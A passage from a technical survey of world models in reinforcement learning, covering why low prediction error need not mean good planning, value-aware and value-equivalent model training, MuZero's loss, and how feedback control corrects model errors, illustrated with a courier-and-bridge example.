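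The same mismatch appears in newer models that predict a latent state, a list of numbers in which a network summarises an image. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) trained one of them, LeWorldModel, further and tested it after each pass through the data. On a block-pushing task, the first pass cut the one-step prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90% to 94.4%. Four more passes cut the remaining error by 11%, but the correlation between error and success across those later checkpoints was −0.010. The task still left room for improvement, since success from starting positions that were rare in the training data began at 80%, reached 89% after the first pass and never went higher. On a navigation task, a 93% cut in error brought no measurable gain in success.

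One possible explanation is the margin rule. Better predictions stop helping once the errors are smaller than the margins, because further improvement no longer changes any choices. But Cheung and He did not measure margins, and their tests could not detect gains smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points.

Poor decisions sometimes come from the planner rather than the world model. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of LeWorldModel whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better for nearby goals, but the two most accurate did worse than random actions for distant goals. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) followed up on this result and found that planning reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The paper attributes this gap to how the planner scores predicted states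 rather than to a flaw in the model.

A low prediction error can even be a bad sign when the model learns its own latent state. In an experiment in *VPFlow* (2026), the network learned a latent state that was trivial to predict. The prediction error fell almost to zero, but the agent never reached its goal.

### Errors that all actions share

An error common to all the actions' values cancels when the actions are compared, so it seems that a model mainly needs to get the differences between actions right. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, using four kinds of latent model on four tasks. They ran 300 action sequences from each starting state and compared the real outcomes with the predicted ones. They then split the squared error exactly into the error in the average outcome, which all the sequences share, and the error in how each sequence's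 outcome differs from that average.

The shared part of the error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Min and colleagues then used the real outcomes to correct one part at a time. In six combinations, correcting the differences between actions led to better choices than correcting the shared part, even though it left more total error. Correcting the shared part did not lead to clearly better choices in any of the 16. A separate study with LeWorldModel suggested the opposite on two tasks, so the pattern does not always hold.

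The exception makes sense because cancellation applies to errors in *value*, and these models predict *states*. Suppose two actions lead to positions 1 and 3 and the goal is at 1. If the model places both outcomes 2 units too low, at −1 and 1, the planner wrongly picks the second action, because the same error moves the first predicted outcome away from the goal and the second onto it. In 72 training runs, Min and colleagues found that some of their training objectives improved predictions of the differences between actions, but they could not confirm that the agents then succeeded more often.

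### Decision-relevant prediction error

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether the location of an error matters, using a small world where the relevant information is known exactly. An agent on an 8 × 8 grid must pick up a key, pass through a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six describe a fixed colour, a light that switches at every step and two moving objects, none of which affect the task.

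Their measure, decision-relevant prediction error (DRPE), compares a simulated run with a real one under the same actions for H = 10 steps:

DRPE = E[ (1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)² ]

Here sₜⱼ is the true value of dimension j at step t and ŝₜⱼ is the predicted one. The weight wⱼ reflects how much the value of the best policy changes, on average, when dimension j alone changes. Wang and colleagues could compute the weights exactly because the relevant part of the world has only 16,384 states. The agent's horizontal position has the largest weight, 0.29, and the six irrelevant dimensions have weight 0. Total error uses the same formula with equal weights on all twelve dimensions.

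The experiment covered 55 models, all tested with the same planner design. Forty-eight were the true dynamics with chosen amounts of noise added to the relevant and irrelevant dimensions, and the other seven were neural networks trained on data. Across all 55, the rank correlation with planning success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for DRPE. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success. Among the 48 noisy models, the correlations were −0.32 and −0.98. Marking each dimension as relevant or irrelevant worked as well as using the exact weights.

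| Model | Total error | DRPE | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics, no added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant dimensions | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mainly on relevant dimensions | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Network trained on 20,000 transitions | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
| Network trained on 12,000 transitions | 0.355 | 0.383 | 70% |
| Network trained to predict only relevant dimensions | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |

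The second and third models have almost the same total error, but their success rates differ by 60 percentage points. Success depended on the amount of relevant noise, as the margin rule suggests. It stayed at 97% while the noise was at most a tenth of a grid cell, then fell to 85% at a fifth and 46% at three tenths. The planner rounds predicted positions to the nearest cell, which removes small errors before they can affect a choice.

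Part of this result is true by construction, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the planner reads only the six relevant dimensions and noise on the others could not have affected it. DRPE fails the harder test in the last three rows of the table. The network with the lowest DRPE almost never reached the goal, because its simulated states drifted away from anything in its training data, while the network with the highest DRPE did nearly as well as the best of the three. Among all seven trained networks, both measures had a correlation of +0.43 with success, which is the wrong sign. The evidence for DRPE therefore comes almost entirely from models with artificial noise.

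Two further experiments show differences that an average can hide. In the first, the planner searched one, two or four steps ahead. Noise on irrelevant dimensions was harmless at every depth, but noise on relevant dimensions did more damage the deeper the search, because deeper searches rely on states that have accumulated more noise.

The second concerned a rare event. A network trained only on random moves had very few examples of the agent picking up the key. At the moment of pickup, it predicted 0.19 for the "carrying" variable, but the door opens only at 0.5 or above. The agent therefore could not reach the goal in the network's simulations, and it wandered near the wall and never succeeded. Yet the network's average error on that variable, 0.070, was slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on more balanced data. The same problem arises with the courier's bridge, if it fails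 one day in ten. A model that always predicts a safe crossing is right 90% of the time, but it recommends the wrong route every day.

### Where the relevance weights come from

Which errors matter depends on the task as well as on the world. Wang and colleagues added a second task in which the fixed colour shows which of two goals is real, while the other is a hazard. One model had noise on the colour and another had the same noise on the switching light. Both succeeded 97% of the time on the original task. On the new one, the model with noise on the colour fell to 82%, with most of its failures ending in the hazard, while the other model stayed at 97%. The model that did worse had the lower total error, 0.310 against 0.333. Wang and colleagues describe the rankings as reversing between tasks, but the models' success rates were equal on the original task and differed only on the new one.

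In the courier example, changing the stakes can reverse which of two equally inaccurate models leads to the right decision. Suppose the bridge fails with probability 0.03, and two models put that probability at 0.001 and 0.059, so both are off by 0.029. With the usual parcel, the bridge has an expected value of 6.7, compared with 5 for the road. A courier using the optimistic model rightly crosses the bridge, while one using the pessimistic model takes the road and loses 1.7 on average. Now suppose the parcel is fragile, so that a failure loses 1,000 instead of 100. The break-even failure probability drops to 5/1,010, or about 0.005. The pessimistic model still leads to the road, which is now the right choice, and the optimistic model still leads to the bridge, which is now worse than the road by 25.3 on average.

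Wang and colleagues found the relevance weights by solving the true environment, which an agent with a wrong model cannot do. They also tried a method such an agent could use. They trained a world model, computed a value function inside it, and measured how much the value changed when they altered each dimension. This method put 39% to 42% of the total weight on dimensions that did not matter, and the resulting DRPE had a correlation of −0.24 with success, no better than total error. Even a small mistake in the weights can make DRPE a much worse predictor of success. Adding only the fixed colour to the exact list of relevant dimensions weakened the correlation among the 48 noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45.

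Judging which errors matter requires knowledge that a wrong model may lack, and better estimation would solve only part of this problem. The courier's model leaves out the wind, so changing the wind has no effect in it. Any relevance measure computed from that model therefore gives wind a weight of zero, although checking the weather would earn 0.6 a day. A similar problem affects the network that never learned about picking up the key. In its model the door can never open, so the key's location makes no difference. Lambert and colleagues faced another form of the problem when they improved learning from small datasets by giving more weight to transitions near the best trajectory, because they had to know that trajectory in advance. Information about relevance has to come at least partly from outside the model, either from someone who understands the task or from the results of real decisions.

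### Should decisions be the test?

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers who present a world model as a tool for controlling robots or vehicles should show that it leads to good decisions. The paper sorts the evidence into levels. The lowest level covers whether generated video looks plausible. Higher levels cover whether a change of action produces the correct change in outcome and whether the model ranks policies correctly, and the top level covers whether using the model improves decisions. Good scores on the lower levels should not make up for failures on the higher ones. Developers should also declare in advance which tasks, policies and planning horizon the model is for.

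Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty works on world models for control and related uses. Only about a dozen checked whether the model ranked policies correctly. Essentially none measured what they call the exploitability gap, which is the value a model predicts for a policy optimised against it, minus that policy's real value. For the courier who estimates 0.01 when the truth is 0.10, the gap is 9.9 a day, which is how much the model overestimates the bridge's value. A test on a fixed set of policies can miss this gap because optimisation may find a policy outside the set. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) adds that none of the benchmarks it classes as tests of world models carries out the actions and checks what happens.

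Other benchmarks test models by acting on their predictions. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 14 models a single score that combined 16 measures of video quality. The score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings but only 0.360 with success at planning robot actions. The second correlation is weak evidence because *WorldArena* tested only six models as planners, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.9. *World-In-World* found that visual quality did not guarantee success, which depended more on how well actions controlled the predicted outcome.

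Some evidence favours the easier measures. Ma and colleagues asked people to score simulated robot runs for agreement with the real ones, and visual measures predicted the scores well, with an average correlation of 0.78. But the human scale itself gave points for visual quality, which must account for some of the agreement. Measures of background stability correlated negatively with the scores, since a model can do well on them by generating a still image regardless of the robot's actions. Yu and colleagues accept that an easier measure can replace a decision test where someone has checked that the two agree, but they object to assuming that they do.

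Testing a world model by the decisions made with it has drawbacks. Estimating a policy's real value takes many runs, and on real robots each run is slow and can rarely be restarted from exactly the same state. Developers can also tune a model to a public test. When an agent succeeds, the world model may not be the reason. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists other possible causes, such as extra training data or a better search, and recommends removing components one at a time to tell them apart. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) considers real-world performance the best measure of a model's usefulness but notes that it reveals little about what went wrong when an agent fails.

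A model can also pass by luck. *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, gives a model five action sequences whose real results are known and scores the one it rates highest. The best sequence scores 0 and a random one scores 1. In a button-pressing task, the real rewards for the five sequences are 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33, so choosing the second-best gives a score of 348/587, or 0.59. Because errors can cancel and leave the right sequence on top, Reka also reports how far the predicted rewards were from the real ones. The benchmark does not test long tasks in which the agent has to react to what happens.

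A decision test covers only the tasks in it, which is the strongest reason to keep measuring predictions too. The courier's optimistic model, which estimates 0.001 for a bridge that fails 3% of the time, passes every test with the usual parcel but fails badly with a fragile one. Someone who compared the estimate with the bridge's record could have seen which parcels the error would matter for. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the error separately for each dimension of the state, and separately checking the rare events on which a decision depends. A decision test gives the most relevant evidence for a model with one known use, but a good result on today's task is not enough if the model will later be used for tasks that nobody has specified.

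## Training a model on what decisions depend on

If only some of a model's errors change decisions, a designer can train the model to avoid those errors and leave the rest uncorrected. Researchers call this decision-aware training. In its most common form, the model is scored on the values computed with it, so predicting details that don't affect those values doesn't improve its score.

### Value-aware model learning

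Maximum likelihood, the usual training method, chooses the model P̂ that makes the recorded transitions most probable:

maximise E[ log P̂(s, a, s′) ]

The formula contains no rewards or values, so it takes no account of what an error would cost. In 2017 Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski proposed value-aware model learning (VAML), the earliest of the value-based methods covered by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. With expectations in place of samples, its objective is

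minimise E[ max over V of ( Σ [P(s, a, s′) − P̂(s, a, s′)] V(s′) )² ]

The sum over next states s′ is the error in the expected value of the next state, which is the one-step error from the proof of the simulation lemma. Nobody knows the true value function in advance, so the loss takes the worst case over a chosen set of candidates V.

That set determines how strict the loss is. If it contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the worst case equals the total variation distance, and the loss is no more selective than before. If it contains only functions that change gradually from one state to its neighbours, the worst case is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* that this distance still measures how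 far apart two distributions are when they don't overlap. With this distance, a model that misplaces a robot arm by a millimetre incurs only a small loss.

Searching for the worst V at every training step is difficult, so Farahmand's 2018 iterative version (IterVAML) uses only the agent's current estimate of the value function. The agent fits the model to that estimate, uses the model to improve the estimate, and repeats.

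A courier whose model has room for only one failure probability can see the difference from maximum likelihood. Nine trips in ten carry an ordinary parcel, the bridge fails with probability 0.02, and a failure loses 100. On the tenth trip the parcel is fragile and a failure loses 1,000, but the courier crosses so slowly that the probability is only 0.001. The bridge is the better route for both kinds, with expected values of 7.8 and 8.99 against the road's 5. Maximum likelihood sets the one number to the average failure rate, 0.0181. That is above the break-even point of about 0.005 for fragile parcels, so the courier sends them by road and loses 3.99 on each. The value-aware loss weights each error by what a failure would lose:

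0.9 × (110(p − 0.02))² + 0.1 × (1,010(p − 0.001))²

This is smallest at p ≈ 0.0028, which leads to the right route for both kinds of parcel. But this value describes the bridge poorly, because it understates the risk on ordinary trips by a factor of seven.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the same idea into a definition. A Bellman update takes a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state. It returns the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted expectation of v after it:

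(T_π v)(s) = E[ r + γv(s′) ]

Repeating this update from any starting v converges to the value function of π. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if they give the same update for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 4 or a state worth 8. A model that predicts the action always leads to a state worth 6 produces the same update, since the average of 4 and 8 is 6. But half of the real runs reach the worse state, which the model never predicts. If someone later forbids that state, the model won't show that the action breaks the rule half the time.

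Adding functions to 𝒱 removes models like this one. Let a, b and c be a model's probabilities for the states worth 4, 8 and 6. They sum to 1, and the update is right if 4a + 8b + 6c = 6, which simplifies to a = b. The acceptable models are the one that gives the state worth 6 for certain (a = b = 0), the true model (a = b = ½), and every mixture of the two. If 𝒱 also includes a function that equals 1 in the state worth 4 and 0 elsewhere, a model must also match that function's true expectation, which is the ½ probability of reaching that state. This makes a = b = ½, so only the true model is left.

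Adding policies has a similar effect. Suppose the only policy in Π is to toss a coin each morning to choose between the bridge and the road. A model that swaps the two routes, along with their payoffs, gives the right update for this policy for any v, because the coin picks each route equally often. But a planner using that model would always pick the worse route. Adding the policy "always take the bridge" to Π reveals the error, because the model gives the road's update for that policy.

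Grimm and colleagues calculated how fast the class of acceptable transition models shrinks as policies and functions are added, when the rewards are known. With |S| states, |A| actions, m suitably independent policies and k independent functions in 𝒱, the class has at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) free dimensions. Only the true model remains when m = |A| and k = |S|. For 100 states and 4 actions, an unrestricted model has 39,600 free dimensions, and four policies and ten functions still leave up to 36,000. A designer who can keep 𝒱 small therefore has a lot of freedom to choose a simple model.

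That freedom helps most when the model is too small to represent the world. Grimm and colleagues trained models of limited capacity on data from random actions in two small games and in cartpole. Planning with value-equivalent models earned more reward than planning with maximum-likelihood models, especially when capacity was most limited. Grimm and colleagues also proved that maximum likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the approach as a task-relevant misspecification, in which the model gives correct values even where it predicts observations incorrectly.

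### Proper value equivalence

A planner needs the values of policies, and most functions v aren't the value of any policy. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore drops 𝒱 and requires only that each policy in Π have the same value function in the model as in the world. Unlike the original class, the class of models that meet this requirement need not shrink to the true model, even if Π contains every policy. In one of the paper's experiments, a model of a four-room maze allowed diagonal moves that the real maze forbids, yet gave every policy its correct value.

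Any such model is good enough for optimal planning, because it ranks all policies correctly. The result still holds if Π contains only the deterministic policies, but Grimm and colleagues showed that it can fail if even one deterministic policy is missing, because that policy may be the only optimal one.

The guarantee covers only expected value. If nothing the agent does later can change the values 4, 8 and 6, the model with the sure 6 gives every policy its correct value but still leaves out the bad state. For an agent that cares about the spread of outcomes, this is a problem even before anyone forbids anything. Such an agent might prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 4 or 8, but it takes the gamble because the model predicts a sure 6. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) proved that proper value equivalence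 is insufficient for such agents in general, and proposed matching distributions of returns instead. The version that works for every measure of risk is intractable, so in the practical version the designer has to choose the measures in advance.

### The MuZero loss

The best-known use of these ideas is MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. It encodes the current observation as a latent state z₀. One learned function takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state and the reward. Another takes a latent state and predicts its value and a promising policy. To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search inside this model, simulating many sequences of actions and looking further along the promising ones.

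In training, MuZero starts from a recorded state, runs the model for K steps under the recorded actions, and compares its predictions with what happened. A simplified form of the loss from Grimm and colleagues is

Σₖ [ (Vₜ₊ₖ − v(zₖ))² + (rₜ₊ₖ − r̂(zₖ))² ]

The sum runs from k = 0 to K. The target Vₜ₊ₖ is several steps of real reward plus an estimate of the value after them. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) gives the full loss, which adds a term for the policy and uses cross-entropy instead of squared error. No term compares the latent state with the next observation.

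Under a smoothness assumption, a small MuZero loss implies a small error in proper value equivalence, but only for the policy that collects the data. Optimal planning is guaranteed only if the equivalence holds for every deterministic policy, and there are too many of these to train on. Grimm and colleagues tried to cover more policies by storing past ones and training the model on their values too. This slightly improved the median score across 57 Atari games.

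### Why the loss is biased for stochastic models

The loss has a further problem when the model is stochastic. In theory, it compares the expected value of the next state under the model with that under the real environment, but in practice the agent compares the values of one real next state and one drawn from the model. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) showed that this sampled loss is *uncalibrated*, meaning that a model can minimise it and still give the wrong expected value.

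The reason is a variance term. Write μ for the true expected value, and x̂ and x for the states drawn from the model and the world. If the draws are independent,

E[ (V(x̂) − V(x))² ] = (E[V(x̂)] − μ)² + Var V(x̂) + Var V(x)

The first term on the right is the error that training should reduce. The last is fixed by the world. The middle one penalises the model for predicting more than one outcome, even if the world has more than one. For the action that leads to 4 or 8, the true average is 6 and the world's variance is 4:

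| Model's prediction | Squared error in expected value | Model's variance | Sampled loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 8 with equal chance (the truth) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| A sure 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A sure 7 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The true model has the highest sampled loss of the three. If the world has no state worth 6, training on this loss favours the model that predicts a certain 7 over the true model, and the action's estimated value is then 1 too high. More data doesn't help, because the bias is in the expected loss.

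Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing at least two next states from the model for each real transition, estimating the variance of their values and subtracting it. This is feasible because an agent can sample its own model repeatedly, even though it usually can't replay the world from the same state. In the last column of the table, the truth and the sure 6 tie, and the sure 7 does worse. The tie is correct for a loss that depends only on expected value.

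MuZero also trains its value function through simulated steps, which causes a separate bias even if the model is perfect. When the model draws the state worth 4, the real next state is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8, so the average training target is 6. The average target is also 6 when the model draws the state worth 8, so training pulls the two estimates together. Subtracting the variance doesn't fully solve this, because it corrects only the average and a planner needs the value of each state. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss for the model and training the value function separately, comparing each state's estimate with the reward and estimated value that follow that same state.

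A deterministic model has no variance, so it avoids the bias, and Voelcker and colleagues proved that one can be sufficient even in a stochastic world. They assumed that the state space is connected and bounded, and that transitions, encodings and values vary continuously. The average value of the possible next states lies between their lowest and highest values, so under these conditions some state has exactly that average value, and the model can predict that state. With only the values 4, 7 and 8 available, no such state exists. The proof covers one step and one value function, and it doesn't show that training will find the model.

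In tests on randomly generated finite worlds, the corrected loss gave the lowest error in predicted values except where transitions were nearly deterministic. It clearly improved MuZero-style training on simulated humanoid robots but made less difference on simulated dogs. Stochastic models outperformed deterministic ones on the dogs, although the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that randomness makes a model's errors harder to exploit. Stochastic models did not have the same advantage on the humanoids, so it remains unclear from these experiments which kind of model to use.

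### Policies outside the training data

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's model is accurate enough to find better policies than the ones it learned from. The researchers trained 30 agents on cartpole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander (a spacecraft-landing game), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments are deterministic, so the variance problem does not explain the results.

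The model predicted the rewards of the agent's own policy almost perfectly over a few steps, but its errors grew with the number of steps and as the sequence of actions became less likely under that policy. In cartpole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training evaluated the same agents' later policies very inaccurately. This limits planning, because an agent looking for a better policy needs to evaluate policies it has not yet tried.

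The planning tests supported this. MuZero normally uses its learned policy to guide the search. He and colleagues gave all actions equal weight instead, and estimated the value at the end of each branch by random play inside the model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In cartpole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. When the learned policy guided the search again, planning improved on that policy in cartpole and Lunar Lander, though by less than it did with the true dynamics. Planning did not improve on the policy in Breakout.

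He et al. found that the learned policy reduces the effect of the model's errors by keeping the search near actions that the agent often takes, where the model is more accurate. MuZero's success is therefore weak evidence that its model is right about unfamiliar plans. The experiment used random play at the end of each branch, which makes it a harsher test than normal use, and the results cover only MuZero, without the extra training signals that later systems add.

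A small example shows the same difficulty. If the agent discovers a new way to act in the state worth 4 that raises its value to 7, the risky action becomes worth 7.5. But the model that treats this action as a sure 6 never predicts reaching that state, so its estimate stays at 6. If the agent is then offered a sure 7 as an alternative, it takes it and loses 0.5 compared with the risky action.

Models that predict next states also go out of date as the policy changes, so they still need new data. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compared a model that kept learning with one frozen early in training. Late in training, the frozen model's agreement on the comparisons it rated as clearest was 53–64%, against 88–93% for the model that kept learning. But unlike value targets, which depend on a policy, the targets for predicting states are facts about the world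 that remain true when the policy changes.

### Other decision-aware methods

Wei and colleagues sorted 46 papers into four groups, of which value equivalence is the largest. *Distribution correction* reweights the training data to correct for differences between the model and the world, or between old and new policies. *Differentiable planning* treats the planner as part of the network, so training can adjust the model directly to improve the result of planning. *Control as inference* treats reward as evidence that a run succeeded, and derives the training objectives for the model and the policy from one probabilistic problem.

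This last approach can produce a model that is inaccurate by design. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and the policy to maximise the same lower bound on the expected return. In a stochastic world, the best model for this bound multiplies each run's true probability by its return, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the two outcomes worth 4 and 8 are whole runs, the model gives the better one a probability of two thirds, so its average return is 6.67 instead of 6. The method avoids overestimating the policy by penalising runs that are more likely in the model than in the world. Anyone who used the model without this penalty to estimate risk would get answers that are too optimistic, because the model overstates the probability of high-return runs.

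### General models and decision-aware models compared

The main argument for decision-aware training is that a model with limited capacity should use that capacity where decisions depend on its predictions. The evidence is strongest for small models. Wei and colleagues describe a loss that weights prediction errors by how steeply the value function changes. With large networks, this loss led to much the same solutions as maximum likelihood on two simulated robots. It did better than maximum likelihood when the network had fewer layers or the state included irrelevant dimensions. A related method that matches policy gradients did well on a simple control problem with irrelevant dimensions but had no advantage on simulated robots.

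A model trained on a general loss can also fail to learn what matters even when it has ample capacity. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, describes a model trained to predict the next item in a sequence. One hidden quantity affected the whole sequence, but tracking it would have reduced the total prediction loss by only about 0.3%, and the model did not learn it. The same kind of model learned the quantity when Vakalis added a separate output trained to predict it.

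The same work shows that a model trained to predict a single value can learn little about the variables behind it. Vakalis generated images from four task variables and a much more conspicuous distraction. A model trained to predict one combination of the variables, which stood in for value, captured about 10% of their variation, while one trained to predict all four captured 76.5%. Models trained on one, two, three or four independent combinations captured that many variables. The result applies to variables that the model doesn't learn in some other way. When the variables were easy to see in every image, training the model to reconstruct the images was enough for it to learn them.

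General models work better when the tasks are not known in advance. An agent that can predict where actions lead can plan for any goal whose reward it can compute, which is why *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) favours predictive models for agents that must work in kitchens, offices and warehouses. *World Action Planner* (2026) proves a version of this claim by comparing a predictive model with imitation learning, in which an agent copies expert actions. The predictive model does better when there are many tasks relative to the size of the state space and the accuracy each task requires, but imitation does better when there are few tasks and the state space is large. The proof assumes that the planner can score any task's reward, so it shows no advantage for a goal that nobody can specify.

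The two approaches become more alike as the number of goals grows. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) examines when an agent's learned values determine the world's transitions. In a finite deterministic world, the exact values for almost any single reward function are enough. In a stochastic world, one reward function is generally not enough, even with the values of every policy at every discount factor. It is enough to have as many suitably varied reward functions as there are states. For example, a reward for reaching the bad state distinguishes the true even chance from the sure 6.

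Fewer goals were enough in their experiments. They trained an agent to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions, then recovered a model of the arm from the agent's learned values. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal for goals the agent had never seen, including a target speed for the joints. The arm is deterministic, so bad outcomes could not be hidden by averaging. In a four-room maze, one goal was enough when moves were deterministic, but a version with random teleporting needed 20 goals.

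Many designers combine the two kinds of training. TD-MPC, a robot-control method in the survey by Wei and colleagues, trains its model to predict values, rewards and the model's own next latent state. With a single set of training settings, it substantially outperformed earlier methods on 104 control tasks. Training it across 80 tasks first nearly doubled its performance when it was adapted to new ones. *GigaBrain-0.5M** (2026), a paper on a robot-control system, reports that a world model ran fastest when it predicted only value, but estimated value less accurately than when it also predicted the future. Predicting states can therefore help even when the planner uses only value.

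The most important question about a limit on harm is whether the designer knows it before training. If so, the designer can add it as a training target with its own cost function and output, so that the model has to get the probability of the harm right as well as the expected reward. A limit set later may depend on a distinction the model has already discarded. Suppose the courier's customers start to demand a failure risk of at most 0.01 on ordinary trips. The bridge's true risk is 0.02, but the value-aware model estimates it at 0.0028, which wrongly makes the bridge acceptable. The maximum-likelihood estimate of 0.0181 correctly rules the bridge out, although that model chose the wrong route for fragile parcels. The courier can fix the value-aware model only by refitting it to the trip records, so anyone who trains a model this way should keep the raw data.

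## Correcting model errors through feedback

An agent that fixes all its actions in advance depends on its world model for the whole plan. Observing the result of each action before choosing the next lets an agent correct some of the model's mistakes as they appear. Control theorists call this feedback, and they have worked out how much model error it can compensate for and several ways it can make things worse.

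### A cart on a sloping bridge

Suppose the courier pushes a cart across a bridge whose deck slopes down on both sides of the centre line. Let x be the cart's distance from that line, positive on one side and negative on the other. After one step the distance is

x′ = ax + u + noise

Here a = 1.2, so the slope alone increases the distance by 20% at every step. The courier's sideways push is u, and the noise is a gust of wind with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The courier wants to keep the average squared distance small and doesn't mind how hard the pushes are. If the courier knew a, the best push would be u = −ax, which cancels the drift and leaves only the latest gust. With an estimate â, the courier pushes u = −âx instead.

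If â = 1.1 and the cart starts 10 cm off the line, a courier who fixes every push in advance plans one push of 11 cm, which the model predicts will centre the cart, and no pushes after that. The push actually leaves the cart 1 cm off, and the slope increases this error to 32 cm by the twentieth step. The gusts cause larger errors, which accumulate and are amplified by the slope. After 20 steps, their combined standard deviation is 5.8 metres, assuming the bridge is wide enough. Even a perfect estimate of a would not prevent this spread, because a plan made in advance cannot respond to gusts.

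A courier who looks at the cart before each push gets

x′ = (a − â)x + noise

The slope no longer matters in itself. Only a fraction a − â of each deviation survives to the next step. In the steady state the average squared distance C must reproduce itself, so C = (a − â)²C + noise variance, and therefore

C = noise variance / (1 − (a − â)²)

An error of 0.1 in the estimate raises this cost by 1%, an error of 0.5 raises it by 33%, and an error of 0.9 multiplies it by about 5.3. At an error of 1, the system is unstable because each deviation persists in full while new gusts add to it.

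Any estimate between 0.2 and 2.2 therefore keeps the cart near the line. That range includes models that are wrong about which way the cart rolls. With â = 0.3, the model predicts that the cart will roll back towards the centre by itself, when it really rolls away. The courier's pushes are then too weak, but they still keep the cart near the line because they are in the right direction and are repeated at every step.

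Feedback is much less able to correct errors about what the pushes do. Suppose a push of u moves the cart by bu, while the model assumes b = 1. Even if the courier knows a exactly, the distance follows x′ = a(1 − b)x + noise. With a = 1.2, the cart stays near the line if the pushes have between about 0.17 and 1.83 times the assumed effect. If b = −1, the pushes move the cart in the opposite direction to the one the courier expects, and x′ = 2.4x + noise. A driver makes the same error when reversing a trailer without knowing that it swings the opposite way to the steering wheel. A deviation of 10 cm grows to 24, 58 and 138 cm over three steps, compared with 12, 14 and 17 cm if the courier had done nothing. The courier observes the distance accurately at each step, but responds by pushing harder in the wrong direction.

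### Certainty equivalence

The cart is a small case of the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The state x and the control u are now lists of numbers, and

x′ = Ax + Bu + noise

The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, and B describes how the controls affect it. The agent minimises the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q sets the penalty for deviations and R the penalty for effort. If A and B are known, the best policy is u = Kx for a fixed matrix K. A computer finds K by solving the Riccati equation, which is this problem's version of the Bellman update.

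Certainty equivalence means planning as if the estimated model were the true one. The agent estimates A and B from data, computes the best K for those estimates, and uses it on the real system. Engineers have long worried that this ignores the error in the estimates, so many learning-based methods build in protection against that error.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, showed that the protection reduces performance. If the estimates of A and B are each within ε of the truth, and ε is small enough, certainty equivalence falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times ε². For a robust controller by Dean and colleagues, the bound is a constant times ε. Estimation error usually falls with the square root of the number of samples, so a hundred times more data reduces the first bound a hundredfold and the second only tenfold.

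For small model errors, the extra cost is proportional to the square of the error because the true cost is flat at its minimum. A model error of size ε shifts the computed K by an amount proportional to ε, and a small shift away from the best K raises the true cost in proportion to the square of the shift. For the cart, the extra cost is the noise variance times (a − â)²/(1 − (a − â)²), and this fraction is close to (a − â)² when the error is small.

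Mania and colleagues stress that guaranteeing stability requires a much smaller error for certainty equivalence than for the robust controller. Suppose the courier now dislikes pushing as much as deviating (Q = R = 1), so the best policy pushes back 79% of the distance. For this cart, the theorem for certainty equivalence guarantees stability only for errors below about 0.0005, while the theorem for the robust controller covers errors up to 0.066.

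Those figures describe only what the proofs cover. Certainty equivalence actually keeps this cart stable for any errors up to 0.47 in both a and b, almost a thousand times the limit in its theorem. At an error of 0.066, its control cost is at most 1.6% higher than the best policy's. The guarantee is so weak because its constants must also hold for systems with many interacting variables, where small errors can do more harm than they do to a single cart. In experiments by Dean and colleagues, as in the theory, robust design did better when the model error was moderate, and certainty equivalence did better when it was small.

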